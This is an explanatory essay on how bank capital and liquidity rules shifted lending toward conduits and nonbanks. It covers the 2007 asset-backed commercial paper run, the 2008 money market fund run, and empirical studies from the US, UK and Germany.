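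The 2004 rule raised the charge on short-term liquidity guarantees from nothing to a tenth of the full amount, although people often describe it as loosening the requirement. Its more important effect was to spare banks a much larger increase. Enron, an energy company, had hidden debts in vehicles built much like conduits, and after it failed in 2001, the body that writes US accounting standards decided that banks should put conduits on their balance sheets. If the capital rules had followed the accounts, the charge would have risen to $80 million. Instead, the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004) announced that banks could permanently leave the conduits' assets out of their risk-weighted total.

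Banks still faced the US leverage ratio, which applied to everything on the balance sheet. A gap in the new accounting standard let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet if an outside investor took on the conduit's expected loss, meaning the chance of default multiplied by the likely loss. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny. One industry estimate put the notes that banks sold to transfer it at 0.1% of conduit assets, or $1 million for the $1 billion conduit. The bank remained exposed to nearly all losses above that amount. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its books.

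Here banks sold the likely losses and kept the unlikely ones because the accounting standard made this advantageous. This was almost the reverse of the trade that David Jones described in 2000.

### Did capital rules drive the growth?

The timing suggests that bank capital rules helped drive the growth of asset-backed commercial paper. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and stayed flat for three years. It began growing rapidly again in late 2004, once banks knew which rules would apply. From January 2004 to July 2007, the amount outstanding in the US doubled from $650 billion to $1.3 trillion, making the market larger than that for Treasury bills. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion to $900 billion between September 2004 and July 2007. Mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms, which didn't face the same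 capital rules, showed no such increase. But credit of every kind was booming in those years, so the timing alone can't prove that the rules caused the growth.

Commercial banks overwhelmingly backed their conduits with liquidity guarantees rather than credit guarantees. Liquidity guarantees gave investors almost the same protection but required a tenth of the capital or less. This choice suggests that banks sponsored conduits partly to reduce their capital requirements, since credit guarantees would have served just as well if the only reason had been money market funds' demand for safe short-term assets.

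Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital against conduit assets as against assets on their own balance sheets, and Acharya and colleagues found no conduits sponsored by Spanish or Portuguese banks. This also suggests that the capital saving made sponsoring conduits worthwhile, though the evidence comes from only two countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways.

Banks earned little from conduits even without a full capital charge. Deutsche Bank reported €6 million of fees on €6.3 billion of conduit commitments, and Bank of New York Mellon reported $3 million on $3.2 billion. Both equal about 0.1% a year, or $1 million on a $1 billion conduit. A full capital charge would have exceeded these fees even if it had cost banks only 0.20 percentage points, half the figure in the calculation that Admati and colleagues criticized.

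Acharya and colleagues tested whether the banks with the least capital used conduits most, using data from 2000 to 2006 on 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets. They compared each bank's conduit paper, as a share of its equity, with two measures of its capital, one of which was economic capital, defined as book equity divided by total assets. A bank whose economic capital ratio was one standard deviation lower had more liquidity-guaranteed paper, by about 10 percentage points of its equity, against an average of 25%. The result held when they compared each bank with itself over time.

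The other measure was the regulatory Tier 1 ratio, for which the relationship was weak and statistically insignificant. Acharya and colleagues expected this, because a bank that uses conduits to improve its regulatory ratio will not look short of regulatory capital. The explanation is sensible, but it means that a weak result on this measure couldn't have been strong evidence against their theory.

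A further check used credit guarantees, which saved banks no capital. If weaker banks were simply short of equity and keen to invest, they should also have used more of these guarantees. The relationship was statistically insignificant, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the estimate is imprecise. In the main version of the test, a bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation lower had credit-guaranteed paper worth about 2.4 percentage points more of its equity. That difference is larger than the average amount of such paper, which was only 1.8% of bank equity, but the data are too noisy to show whether the effect is real or zero.

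In *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage*, Chen (2022) matched the 18% of US bank holding companies in the sample that used the liquidity-guarantee exemption with similar ones that didn't. The users' Tier 1 ratios were 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher, depending on the matching method, and the gap remained after Chen adjusted for the assets that the exemption left out. Investors also marked down these banks' shares when their conduits' paper became very short-term, and Chen suggests that this pressure made the banks hold more capital.

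So banks that were not desperate used conduits too. But Chen also regards the exemption as a loophole, and the result is more informative about which banks used it than about whether it mattered. The evidence that capital rules shaped the conduits is strong, but these studies don't measure how much of the $1.3 trillion would have existed under a full capital charge.

### The run of August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value some of the assets. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper jumped from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the federal funds rate, the benchmark for overnight loans between US banks. Money market funds and other investors stopped buying new paper as their old paper fell due. By December the amount outstanding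 had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion, and the average maturity of the remaining paper had fallen from 32 days to 15.

This was a run, but unlike depositors at a bank branch, the investors didn't have to demand their money back early. They only had to let their investments mature over a few weeks and not reinvest.

After 9 August, paper from conduits with extendible-note or SIV guarantees fell by roughly half relative to liquidity-guaranteed paper. When Acharya and colleagues allowed for differences in the conduits' assets, this gap in quantities remained, but much of the gap in interest rates disappeared. They found no clear difference between liquidity and credit guarantees, which suggests that investors saw the two as equivalent even though the capital rules treated them differently.

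Investors in asset-backed commercial paper fared well. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and that figure may be too high, because Acharya and colleagues counted a conduit as defaulting if they couldn't find a statement that it had repaid everyone. No paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted.

Sponsors, rather than outside investors, bore nearly all of the losses. Nobody published the conduits' total losses, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and outside investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. Commercial banks accounted for about three quarters of the sponsors' losses. The range is an informed guess, and State Street's reported loss implies a higher rate of nearly 23% before tax. The split between sponsors and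 investors is more reliable because it is based on which investors were repaid.

A loss of 5–15% on the $1 billion conduit is $50 million to $150 million. The bank had to hold $8 million of capital against the conduit. Even the full capital charge of $80 million would not have covered the largest losses in that range, although a bank facing that charge would probably not have set up the conduit.

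Share prices also fell more at banks with greater exposure to conduits. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits' commercial paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. There was no such difference in any month from January to July.

The damage varied by bank. Conduits had allowed the 30 largest bank sponsors to avoid holding $69 billion of capital, equal to only 6% of their Tier 1 capital. But Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper with $1.3 billion of Tier 1 capital. It couldn't honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August, eight days after the run began.

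None of this shows that bankers knew how much risk they were keeping. In the 2010 version of their paper, Acharya and colleagues acknowledged that all their evidence on losses came after the event and that poor risk management may have contributed. A bank may have knowingly used the exemption and still believed that its top-rated assets were safe.

### Was there also a run on repo?

In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick put the market for repurchase agreements, or repos, at the centre of the panic. In a repo, a dealer sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more, which amounts to a loan secured on the security. The lender advances less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. If the haircut on $100 million of bonds rises from 2% to 20%, the dealer must quickly find another $18 million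 or sell bonds. Gorton and Metrick found that haircuts on securitized bonds rose as fears about the banking system grew, and they saw this as the modern form of a bank run.

Dealers had about $2.5 trillion of repo borrowing in July 2007, nearly twice the amount of asset-backed commercial paper. But much of that borrowing was secured on government-backed debt, which lenders continued to accept. *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), by Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov, examined repo lending by money market funds and by firms that lend out securities. Their lending against private securitized debt fell almost to zero in the crisis, as Gorton and Metrick's account would predict. In dollars, though, the fall was small compared with the fall in asset-backed commercial paper, and it hit a few dealers especially hard.

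Both findings can be right. Gorton and Metrick took their haircuts from loans between dealers, which the later data don't cover, so a larger run may have happened in that market. For money market funds, conduits were clearly the more important link to securitized debt. The conduit evidence is also more direct because Acharya and colleagues compared guarantees of different strength, sometimes from the same sponsor, whereas Gorton and Metrick had to rely on measures of stress across the whole banking system.

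### The run on money market funds in September 2008

In 2007 the money market funds did the running. A year later their own investors ran on them.

The weakness of money market funds was their fixed share price. A fund normally lets investors withdraw at $1.00 a share, even if its assets are worth slightly less. Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and its assets fall from $100 million to $98 million. If half the investors leave at $1.00, they take $50 million. The other half are left with $48 million, or 96 cents a share. Investors therefore have a reason to leave early, as bank depositors do. Marcia Stigum described almost exactly this danger in a 1978 book on the money market.

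For thirty years, though, the danger was mostly hidden. About a dozen funds took losses in 1989–90 when two companies defaulted on their commercial paper, and about a dozen more lost money in 1994 on bets linked to interest rates. Sponsors covered the losses in every case except one, a fund for community banks that failed in 1994 without setting off a wider run. So these funds also had a backstop from their sponsors, but it was voluntary, and investors couldn't be sure how much it would cover.

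In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, which dated from the industry's first year in 1972, took losses on commercial paper issued by Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just failed. Its investors rushed to withdraw, and the run spread to other funds. According to Federal Reserve History, investors took more than $400 billion out of prime funds, which held company and bank debt as well as government debt. Those funds then stopped buying commercial paper, and large companies that relied on it to pay their bills had trouble borrowing.

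The Federal Reserve couldn't ordinarily lend to money market funds because they weren't banks, so it used its emergency powers. It lent to banks that agreed to buy asset-backed commercial paper from the funds, which gave the funds cash to pay investors who were withdrawing. It also financed a new company that bought commercial paper directly from issuers. A third program offered loans to support the funds, but no one used it.

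On 19 September the US Treasury went further and announced that it would guarantee the $1.00 share price for investors in funds that paid a fee to join. The guarantee covered only money already in the funds that day, so that people wouldn't pull insured deposits out of banks to get it. It lasted a year, and the Treasury never had to pay a claim. The Justice Department had once distinguished fund investors from bank depositors because the investors bore the losses, but under the guarantee the government promised to cover those losses.

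The promise expired, but the expectation of help was harder to end. In March 2020, after regulators had rewritten the fund rules twice, investors ran on prime funds again, and the Federal Reserve again lent to banks that bought the funds' assets.

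## How much lending do capital rules move out of banks?

Nonbanks held about 20% of the money lent through US syndicated term loans in 1993 and about 70% in 2014. In these loans, several lenders jointly fund a company and pay out the full amount at the start. The nonbank share rose fastest between 2002 and 2006, when US banks were still under Basel I and regulators were not tightening it, so something other than a new rule must have driven much of that growth. Investors may have wanted the loans, or nonbanks may have become better at judging them. Some economists argue that looser rules on what banks could do helped nonbanks increase their share.

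So a rise in nonbanks' share of lending does little to show that capital rules moved lending out of banks. To measure a rule's effect, an economist needs to compare banks that the rule affected with similar banks that it didn't. The two groups' borrowers must also be similar, because a bank that is short of capital often has struggling borrowers, and it might lend less to them under any rules.

### US company loans, 1993–2014

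*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) compares banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. If two banks hold shares on identical terms and only the one with less capital sells, bad news about the borrower can't explain why only that bank sold. The data come from US supervisors' confidential register of syndicated loans of more than $20 million, which lists every lender's share each year and so shows who sold and who bought.

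Banks with less capital sold more, but the difference was small. A one-percentage-point lower ratio of Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets raised a bank's chance of selling some of its share in a given year by 0.16 points. The ratio averaged 10.0% among banks in the less-capitalized half of the sample and 17.5% among the rest. That gap would change the chance of a sale by about 1.2 points, while banks reduced their holdings in 37% of all cases.

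The effect grew when banks had trouble borrowing. It was also much larger for loans that bank examiners had criticized, at 0.50 points per point of capital, compared with 0.11 for sound loans. Irani and colleagues think this is because bad loans carry higher risk weights. That explanation is doubtful for most of the period, since Basel I gave nearly all company loans the same weight. The reason may instead be that a bank with little capital has more to fear from a loan that is going bad.

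The register also shows roughly where the loans went. In 5,522 cases between 2002 and 2014, a US bank sold its whole share of a term loan to a single new lender. The buyer was another bank in about a third of cases, a collateralized loan obligation (a securitization vehicle for company loans) in 37%, and a mutual fund in 11%. But when banks sold shares of credit lines, other banks bought 92% of them. A credit line obliges the lender to provide cash whenever the borrower asks. Few nonbanks wanted that obligation, so a capital rule is unlikely to move credit lines to them.

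These were also real sales. Unlike the banks that sponsored conduits before 2007, banks short of capital showed hardly any tendency to pass loans to their own affiliates.

The usually quoted estimate from this research is that nonbanks held 3.25 percentage points more of a loan when the banks in its syndicate had capital ratios one standard deviation (2.1 points) lower. The average nonbank share was 23.1%. This estimate compares different loans in the same year, so it lacks the main strength of the test above. Nonbanks may prefer the kind of loan that thinly capitalized banks tend to join. The estimate also depends on how one averages capital ratios across the banks in a syndicate. When capital is one point lower, the nonbank share is about 1.5 points higher in the main version, 0.6 points higher if only the lead bank's capital counts, and 4.3 points higher if banks with larger shares of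 the loan count for more.

Both tests are also limited because they measure how much capital a bank had, not how much a rule required. To study the effect of a requirement, Irani and colleagues used a rule change that banks hadn't expected. Banks had known the international terms of Basel III since 2010, but the version US agencies proposed in June 2012 had some unexpected features, including a tighter limit on mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to earn fees for collecting mortgage payments. Under the old rules, these rights could count for up to 50% of a bank's common equity, and the proposal cut that to 10%. This made banks with large servicing businesses look short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company loans.

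Banks that lost more capital under the proposal sold more loans in the next quarter. Each extra point of shortfall raised the chance of a sale by about 0.4 percentage points, a sizeable effect given that the average chance in one quarter was 2.5%. The effect did not appear when the analysis was repeated with a false announcement date one quarter earlier, which makes it less likely that these banks were selling more anyway.

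The effect on nonbanks is harder to determine. The paper's coefficient implies that nonbank funding rises by about 0.1 percentage points for each point of shortfall, in the same units that give 0.4 points for loan sales. A footnote in the paper gives 9.5 points, but this looks like a scaling error. In a separate comparison, the nonbank share rose by 0.6 points more in loans where a bank had large mortgage servicing rights.

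The cleanest evidence in the study therefore suggests a much smaller shift than 3.25 points. But it covers only one quarter, when the rule was still a proposal. Banks had years to adjust, so the eventual effect could easily have been several times larger.

### What happened to nonbank-funded loans in 2008

Irani and colleagues also followed loans that were outstanding at the end of 2006 through the financial crisis. By the end of 2008, about 66% had left the register because they had ended or shrunk and had not been renewed at a qualifying size. The exit rate was 4.2 percentage points higher for each extra 10 percentage points of funding from broker-dealers, hedge funds and other investment funds, whose own funders could withdraw their money quickly. Funding from insurers and pension funds made no clear difference.

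Borrowers didn't make up for this with other syndicated loans. Among publicly listed companies, those with more nonbank funding also had slower growth in total debt, jobs and assets, though the statistical evidence for these effects was weaker.

Prices followed a similar pattern. For 116 loans with market quotes, the average price was 8.8 points lower in 2008 than in 2007. Loans with a nonbank share one standard deviation (34 percentage points) higher fell by about 1.7 points more. Funds whose investors were prone to withdraw again accounted for the effect. Insurers and pension funds bought more than they sold in 2008, with purchases equal to 13% of their previous holdings and sales equal to 6.5%.

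This comparison is also between different loans, and nonbanks may have picked riskier ones. Irani and colleagues looked for signs of this in the borrowers' finances before the crisis and their performance during it, and found none. That makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out differences that aren't in the data. The funds that caused trouble also supplied only 2% of each loan on average at the end of 2006.

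Irani and colleagues do not conclude that the shift to nonbanks was bad overall, and this caution seems right. They measured some costs in one crisis, but nonbanks may also have brought benefits they didn't measure, such as spreading risk more widely. The results do support the view that the danger comes from lenders whose funders can withdraw their money at short notice, whatever the lender's legal form, since banks that relied on such funding did similar damage to loan prices.

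### US mortgages and the 60% figure

The most quoted estimate of regulation's role comes from *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), a study of US home loans. Nonbanks made roughly 30% of new mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. The share made by online lenders such as Quicken Loans, which the study calls "fintech" lenders, rose from about 3% to 12%.

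Buchak and colleagues first compared counties whose banks came under more pressure after the crisis with counties whose banks came under less. The study used four sources of pressure: capital requirements, the new treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over past mortgages, and the closure of a lenient supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose banks moved to a stricter one. In each case, banks pulled back more where the pressure was greater, and nonbanks partly filled the gap.

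These comparisons suggest that regulation mattered, but they don't show how much of the national total is due to it. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, conventional nonbanks and online nonbanks compete for borrowers, who weigh the interest rate against the lender's convenience. In the model, a "regulatory burden" stops banks from making some of the loans they would otherwise win.

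Nobody can observe this burden directly, so the model estimates it from market shares. In an invented example, banks make 70 loans for every 30 by conventional nonbanks in 2008, and 50 for every 50 in 2015. If the two still charge the same rates and their service hasn't changed, the model attributes the whole drop, from 2.33 bank loans per nonbank loan to one, to the burden, as though banks could now serve only 43% of the customers they could serve before. Online lenders, by contrast, charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others and still gained customers, which in the model means that borrowers increasingly valued their service.

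The next step was to rerun history with one force switched off:

| What changes after 2008 | Rise in nonbank share by 2015 | Portion of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither regulation nor online technology | About 0 points | – |
| Regulation only | About 12 points | 60% |
| Online technology only | About 6 points | 30% |
| Unexplained | About 2 points | 10% |

Some accounts give 55% for regulation and 35% for technology, which are figures from earlier drafts. Buchak and colleagues used them in the abstract of the 2017 Stanford version, and Chicago Booth Review's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* (2017) repeated them from a draft of May that year. The 60% and 30% are the ones to use, since they come from the revision of September 2018, the year the article came out in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The revision also changed the growth to be explained. Nonbanks' market share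 rose from 14% to 38% in the 2017 draft, according to Chicago Booth Review, and from 30% to 50% in the revision.

The 60% estimate is less certain than its fame suggests. The model counts as regulatory burden whatever part of banks' retreat from mortgages prices and service don't explain, so the burden could include other causes, such as managers losing interest in the business. The timing is some evidence that it reflects regulation, since the burden in the model falls slightly from 2008 to 2010 and rises after 2011, as the new rules and lawsuits arrived. But even if the burden is all regulation, it includes lawsuits and stricter supervision as well as capital requirements, and the model doesn't separate them. The result therefore doesn't show that capital requirements caused 60% of the growth of nonbank mortgage lending.

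Government guarantees also made this shift much easier than it would be in most markets. Banks kept 30–50% of the mortgages they made, while nonbanks sold nearly all of theirs. After the crisis, nonbanks sold them mainly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and guarantee them against default. The Federal Housing Administration insured loans to borrowers with weaker credit, and by 2015 nonbanks made 75% of the loans in that program. Because the government or a company it backed already bore most of the risk that homeowners wouldn't pay, a nonbank could grow without finding anyone else willing to bear it.

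This makes it hard to say whether the change was good or bad for stability. Buchak and colleagues point out that nonbanks don't use insured deposits, which could make them preferable to banks as mortgage lenders, but that they depend heavily on the guarantees. A capital rule for banks would probably move far fewer loans out of banks in a market where nonbanks had to find buyers for unguaranteed loans.

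In a separate, related paper, first titled "The Limits of Shadow Banks", Buchak, Matvos and colleagues accounted for banks' choice between keeping and selling mortgages. They then found that disturbances to the market where banks sell mortgages, such as central bank bond purchases, affected lending significantly more than changes in capital requirements did.

### Where the "one third" comes from

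The best direct estimate of leakage comes from the UK. From 1998 to 2007, the Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8% to 23% and averaging 10.8%. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used 132 changes in these minimums to estimate how lending responded.

Such a test would mislead if supervisors had raised requirements at banks whose loans were going bad, but they mostly didn't. Adair Turner, who chaired the Authority, later concluded that its reviews had concentrated on organization, systems and reporting more than on the risks in a bank's business, so the changes in requirements had little to do with a bank's lending. Aiyar and colleagues also found that loan write-offs didn't predict the changes.

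A one-point rise in a British bank's capital requirement cut the growth of its lending to nonfinancial companies by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks seem to have met the higher ratio by lending less, because the amount of capital they held did not change significantly. Irani and colleagues cite an estimate by Berrospide and Edge (2016) that a one-point rise under Basel III cut the growth of US banks' business loans by 1.4 points. The British effect may be so large partly because supervisors often raised one bank's requirement without raising its rivals', so customers could borrow from other banks instead.

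Some of those rivals were branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of its parent, so the parent's home supervisor set its capital requirement, usually at 8%. The study covered 104 UK-regulated banks and 173 foreign branches, and matched each branch with the UK-regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements made those banks cut their lending by 1%, the branches increased theirs by about 3%.

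That sounds as though the branches more than replaced the lost loans, but they were small. The average branch lent £630 million and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion. To get the share of lost lending that branches replaced, Aiyar and colleagues adjusted for size and number:

Leakage = response of branches × (average branch lending ÷ average bank lending) × (number of branches ÷ number of banks)

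Leakage = 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) = about 33%

The published figure is 32.9%, and the small difference comes from rounding. The six versions of the test, each with different controls, gave responses between 2.7 and 3.3, which would put leakage between 30% and 36%. The true uncertainty is wider because the calculation assumes that large branches responded in the same proportion as small ones, and a few large branches could greatly affect the total.

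"About one third" is a fair summary of what the study found, but that lending went to other banks, not to shadow banks as is often implied when the figure is quoted. The study didn't measure lending by domestic nonbanks, and it left out mortgages and other household loans. Aiyar and colleagues think a third is probably a lower bound on total leakage, since companies could also borrow from abroad or sell bonds, although they expected foreign branches to account for the largest part.

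A value of one third for m in the leakage test is reassuring, because it means that most of the lending British banks gave up did not reappear at the foreign branches. The test does not measure whether that was good for the companies that lost their loans.

### A sudden requirement in Germany

In October 2011, during Europe's government debt crisis, the European Banking Authority told 71 large banks to raise their core capital ratio to 9% by June 2012, up from the previous benchmark of 5%. *Effects of Bank Capital Requirements on Lending* (Bednarek, Briukhova and colleagues, 2023) compares the 13 German banks in this group with the other German lenders in a register of loans above €1.5 million.

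Lending slowed at all lenders from late 2011 to 2013, but it slowed most at the 13 banks. Compared with those banks, quarterly lending growth was 2.2 percentage points higher at nonbanks and 1.6 points higher at other banks. The nonbanks that gained most were insurers, finance firms and factoring companies, which buy firms' unpaid invoices.

Nonbanks had the larger growth advantage but started from a much smaller base. Before the change, they supplied 9.6% of the lending in the register, while the other banks supplied 52%. Multiplying each group's advantage by its starting share suggests, very roughly, that the other banks accounted for four times as much of the shift as nonbanks did. As in Britain, the rule affected some banks more than others, so another bank was the obvious alternative for borrowers.

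Neither group replaced all of the lost lending. Total borrowing grew significantly more slowly at companies that had relied heavily on the 13 banks, although the slowdown was smaller for those with better credit. Bednarek and colleagues also found no strong evidence that the 13 banks had lent to nonbanks that then lent to the same kinds of companies, perhaps because the requirement was temporary and left little time to set up such arrangements.

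Nonbanks gained most among medium- and high-risk borrowers, and there was no clear difference among safe ones. David Jones described the reverse under Basel I, when banks had reason to shed their safest loans. A model by Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2019), which Bednarek and colleagues discuss, can account for both. In the model, tightening a flat requirement like Basel I's pushes safe borrowers out of banks, while tightening one that rises with risk pushes out risky borrowers. Two rules can therefore move the same amount of lending to nonbanks but differ in how risky the moved loans are.

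### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

A capital requirement lets a bank make any loan it is prepared to fund with enough equity. Supervisors can also discourage a type of loan directly. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures US bank deposits) and the OCC issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. Among other things, it warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings, before interest, tax and depreciation, would raise concerns in most industries. (The FDIC and the OCC have since withdrawn it.)

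According to Irani and colleagues, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that the guidance drew nonbanks into the market and that these nonbanks may have financed their new loans by borrowing from banks.

If banks lend to the funds that replace them, counting the loans that moved would overstate how much risk left the banks. Suppose a bank turns down a $100 million leveraged loan because of the guidance, and a fund makes it instead with $40 million from its investors and $60 million borrowed from the same bank. All of the lending has moved, but the bank still has $60 million at stake. The bank is safer than before because the fund's investors take the first $40 million of losses, but it remains exposed to the risk that worried the supervisors. The German study looked for this kind of arrangement and didn't find it, but German banks were facing a temporary rule with an eight-month deadline.

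The guidance also shows that capital isn't the only thing that moves lending out of banks. Irani and colleagues cite research by Elliehausen and Hannon (2018) on a US law that limited how credit card companies could manage risk. Some borrowers moved from bank credit cards to finance company loans, although the law didn't concern bank capital.

### Why the estimates can't be averaged

| Rule | Market | Comparison | Size of effect |
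|---|---|---|---|
| Existing capital rules, 1993–2014 (Irani and colleagues) | US syndicated term loans | Loans whose banks had more or less capital, same year | Nonbank share 3.25 points higher when bank capital is 2.1 points lower |
| US proposal for Basel III, 2012 (Irani and colleagues) | US syndicated loans | Banks with larger and smaller surprise shortfalls, same loan | Chance of a sale up 0.4 points in a quarter per point of shortfall; nonbank share up about 0.1 points |
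| Capital rules, lawsuits and stricter supervision, 2008–15 (Buchak and colleagues) | US mortgages | Model fitted to prices and market shares | About 60% of a 20-point rise in the nonbank share |
| Separate minimum for each bank, 1998–2007 (Aiyar and colleagues) | UK lending to nonfinancial companies | Banks under UK requirements and foreign branches | Lending growth down 5.7–8 points per point of capital; foreign branches replaced about a third |
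| European capital exercise, 2011 (Bednarek and colleagues) | German business lending | 13 banks and all other lenders | Nonbank lending growth 2.2 points a quarter higher than at the 13 banks |
| Leveraged lending guidance, 2013 (Kim, Plosser and Santos) | US loans to indebted companies | Lending before and after the guidance | Nonbanks entered the market |

The last column mixes several quantities. The 60% for US mortgages is the share of nonbank growth that regulation caused, while the third for Britain is the share of lost bank lending that other lenders replaced. These two measures can differ widely in the same market. If a rule makes banks give up $30 billion of loans and nonbanks take up $10 billion of it, leakage is a third. If nonbanks grew by $12.5 billion in total, the same rule caused 80% of their growth.

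Only the British study estimates leakage as the test defines it, and in that study the lending moved to foreign banks. The German figure is a gap between growth rates, so it doesn't show how much the 13 banks would have lent without the new requirement.

Most of these studies also compare banks that a rule hits hard with banks that it spares or affects much less, and the less affected banks can compete for the others' business. If a rule raised every bank's requirement equally, more of the lending might go to nonbanks, because borrowers would have no unaffected bank to turn to. Or less lending might leave the affected banks in the first place, because no spared bank would be undercutting them. A regulator considering a general increase in capital requirements would need to know which would happen, and the studies can't settle that.

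## What did liquidity rules move, in the United States and in China?

A liquidity requirement changes which assets banks want to own and how they want to fund themselves, so it can shift lending in different ways than a capital requirement does. In the United States, one such rule made some mortgage securities more valuable, which helped the nonbanks that make the underlying loans. In China, a cap on lending relative to deposits led banks to raise money that didn't count as deposits and to make loans that didn't appear on their balance sheets.

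### What a liquidity rule costs a bank

The liquid assets that a bank holds to meet the liquidity coverage ratio usually earn less than loans, so the cost to a bank that wouldn't otherwise have held them is:

Added cost per dollar of funding = share assumed to leave × (return on loans − return on liquid assets)

Suppose loans earn 2 percentage points more than government bonds, after losses and expenses. Uninsured company deposits, of which the rule assumes 40% will leave, then cost the bank an extra 0.8 points. Insured household deposits, of which it assumes 5% will leave, cost an extra 0.1 points.

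A bank can comply with liquidity rules by finding more stable funding or by buying more liquid assets. *The Liquidity Coverage Ratio a decade on* (Doerr and Drehmann, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that banks have mostly bought liquid assets and changed their funding much less. Banks also tended to lend less.

US banks recovered a little of the cost of the new liquidity requirement through cheaper borrowing. Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou (2026), in *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs*, compared the interest rates that the same money market fund charged different US banks from 2011 to 2015. Rates fell more for banks that had been further short of the requirement. A shortfall one standard deviation larger went with an extra drop of about 0.025 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 0.31%.

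The US rule covered banks with more than $50 billion of assets. Sundaresan and Xiao (2024), in *Liquidity regulation and banks*, found that these banks' liquidity ratios rose by around 20% after 2013, and that the banks furthest below the requirement slowed their lending most. The slowdown appeared in loans banks kept but not in those they securitized. This makes sense because a bank that soon sells a loan doesn't need lasting funding for it.

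Smaller banks, which were exempt, became less liquid, especially where they competed with many covered banks. So some liquidity risk moved to other banks, as some lending did in Britain and Germany when capital requirements rose. The exempt banks were still more liquid on average than the covered ones, but they had less access to funding markets in an emergency.

### How the US rule helped nonbank mortgage lenders

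Nonbank mortgage lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from a warehouse lender, usually a bank, which takes each new mortgage as collateral. The nonbank repays the loan when it sells the mortgage, typically within a couple of months. Its profit therefore depends heavily on what investors will pay for its mortgages.

The liquidity coverage ratio raised that price for one type of mortgage. Ginnie Mae, a US government agency, guarantees securities backed by mortgages that the government insures, mainly through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Under the US rule, $100 of these securities counts as $100 of liquid assets. The same amount from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac counts as only $85, because the government doesn't formally guarantee those securities. A bank can't meet the requirement by making FHA loans and keeping them, because only the securities count.

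In a hypothetical example, a nonbank makes a $200,000 FHA mortgage and sells it for $204,000. Making and financing the loan costs $2,000, so the profit is $2,000. If banks' demand for Ginnie Mae securities raises the sale price to $206,000, the profit doubles to $4,000. The loan is also worth more as collateral, so the warehouse lender can charge less interest. The nonbank can then afford to accept applicants it would previously have turned down. A bank that funds mortgages with deposits and keeps many of the loans gains less from the higher price.

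*Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending* (Gete and Reher, 2020) tested each of these steps. US regulators proposed the rule on 24 October 2013, and few people had expected its exact terms. Banks covered by the rule then bought more Ginnie Mae securities, and the return investors required on them fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to Fannie Mae securities. The average nonbank's cost of warehouse credit fell by 0.9 percentage points.

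Gete and Reher tested whether nonbanks responded by lending more, using mortgage applications to 396 lenders, 123 of them nonbanks, from 2010 to 2015. They simultaneously compared nonbanks with banks, FHA loans with conventional loans, and the years before the rule with the years after. Nonbanks became more willing to make FHA loans, relative both to banks and to conventional loans. A general housing recovery could not explain this, because it would have affected banks too. Nor could a decision by nonbanks to expand everywhere, which would also have affected their conventional loans.

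Nonbanks did become more willing to lend. Their rejection rate for FHA applicants fell by about 2 percentage points relative to banks' rate, compared with an average FHA rejection rate of 13.8%. When Gete and Reher used the change in securities prices instead of the date of the rule, the drop was 0.8 points. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the effect of prices, since other things also changed after 2013.

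A separate comparison of ZIP codes gives an estimate for the whole market. Nonbanks grew faster in places where, before the rule, more borrowers had applied for FHA loans and more of those applications had gone to nonbanks. On this basis, the rule accounts for 1.2 points of the 5.4-point rise in nonbanks' share of all mortgages between 2013 and 2015, or 22%. Within the FHA market, it accounts for 37–48% of their growth. The calculation assumes that the rule had no effect in ZIP codes where nonbanks had received few FHA applications, which probably makes the estimate too low. It also leaves out wider effects on house prices and interest rates, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

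### Could something else explain the US result?

Buchak and colleagues found that banks were also retreating from mortgages because of capital rules and lawsuits. If that retreat was sharpest in FHA lending, it could look like an effect of the liquidity rule. So Gete and Reher repeated the test using only banks. Banks that normally sold their mortgages loosened their FHA standards after the rule, compared with banks that funded loans with deposits. This is the most convincing of their checks, because both groups faced bank regulation but differed in how they funded their loans.

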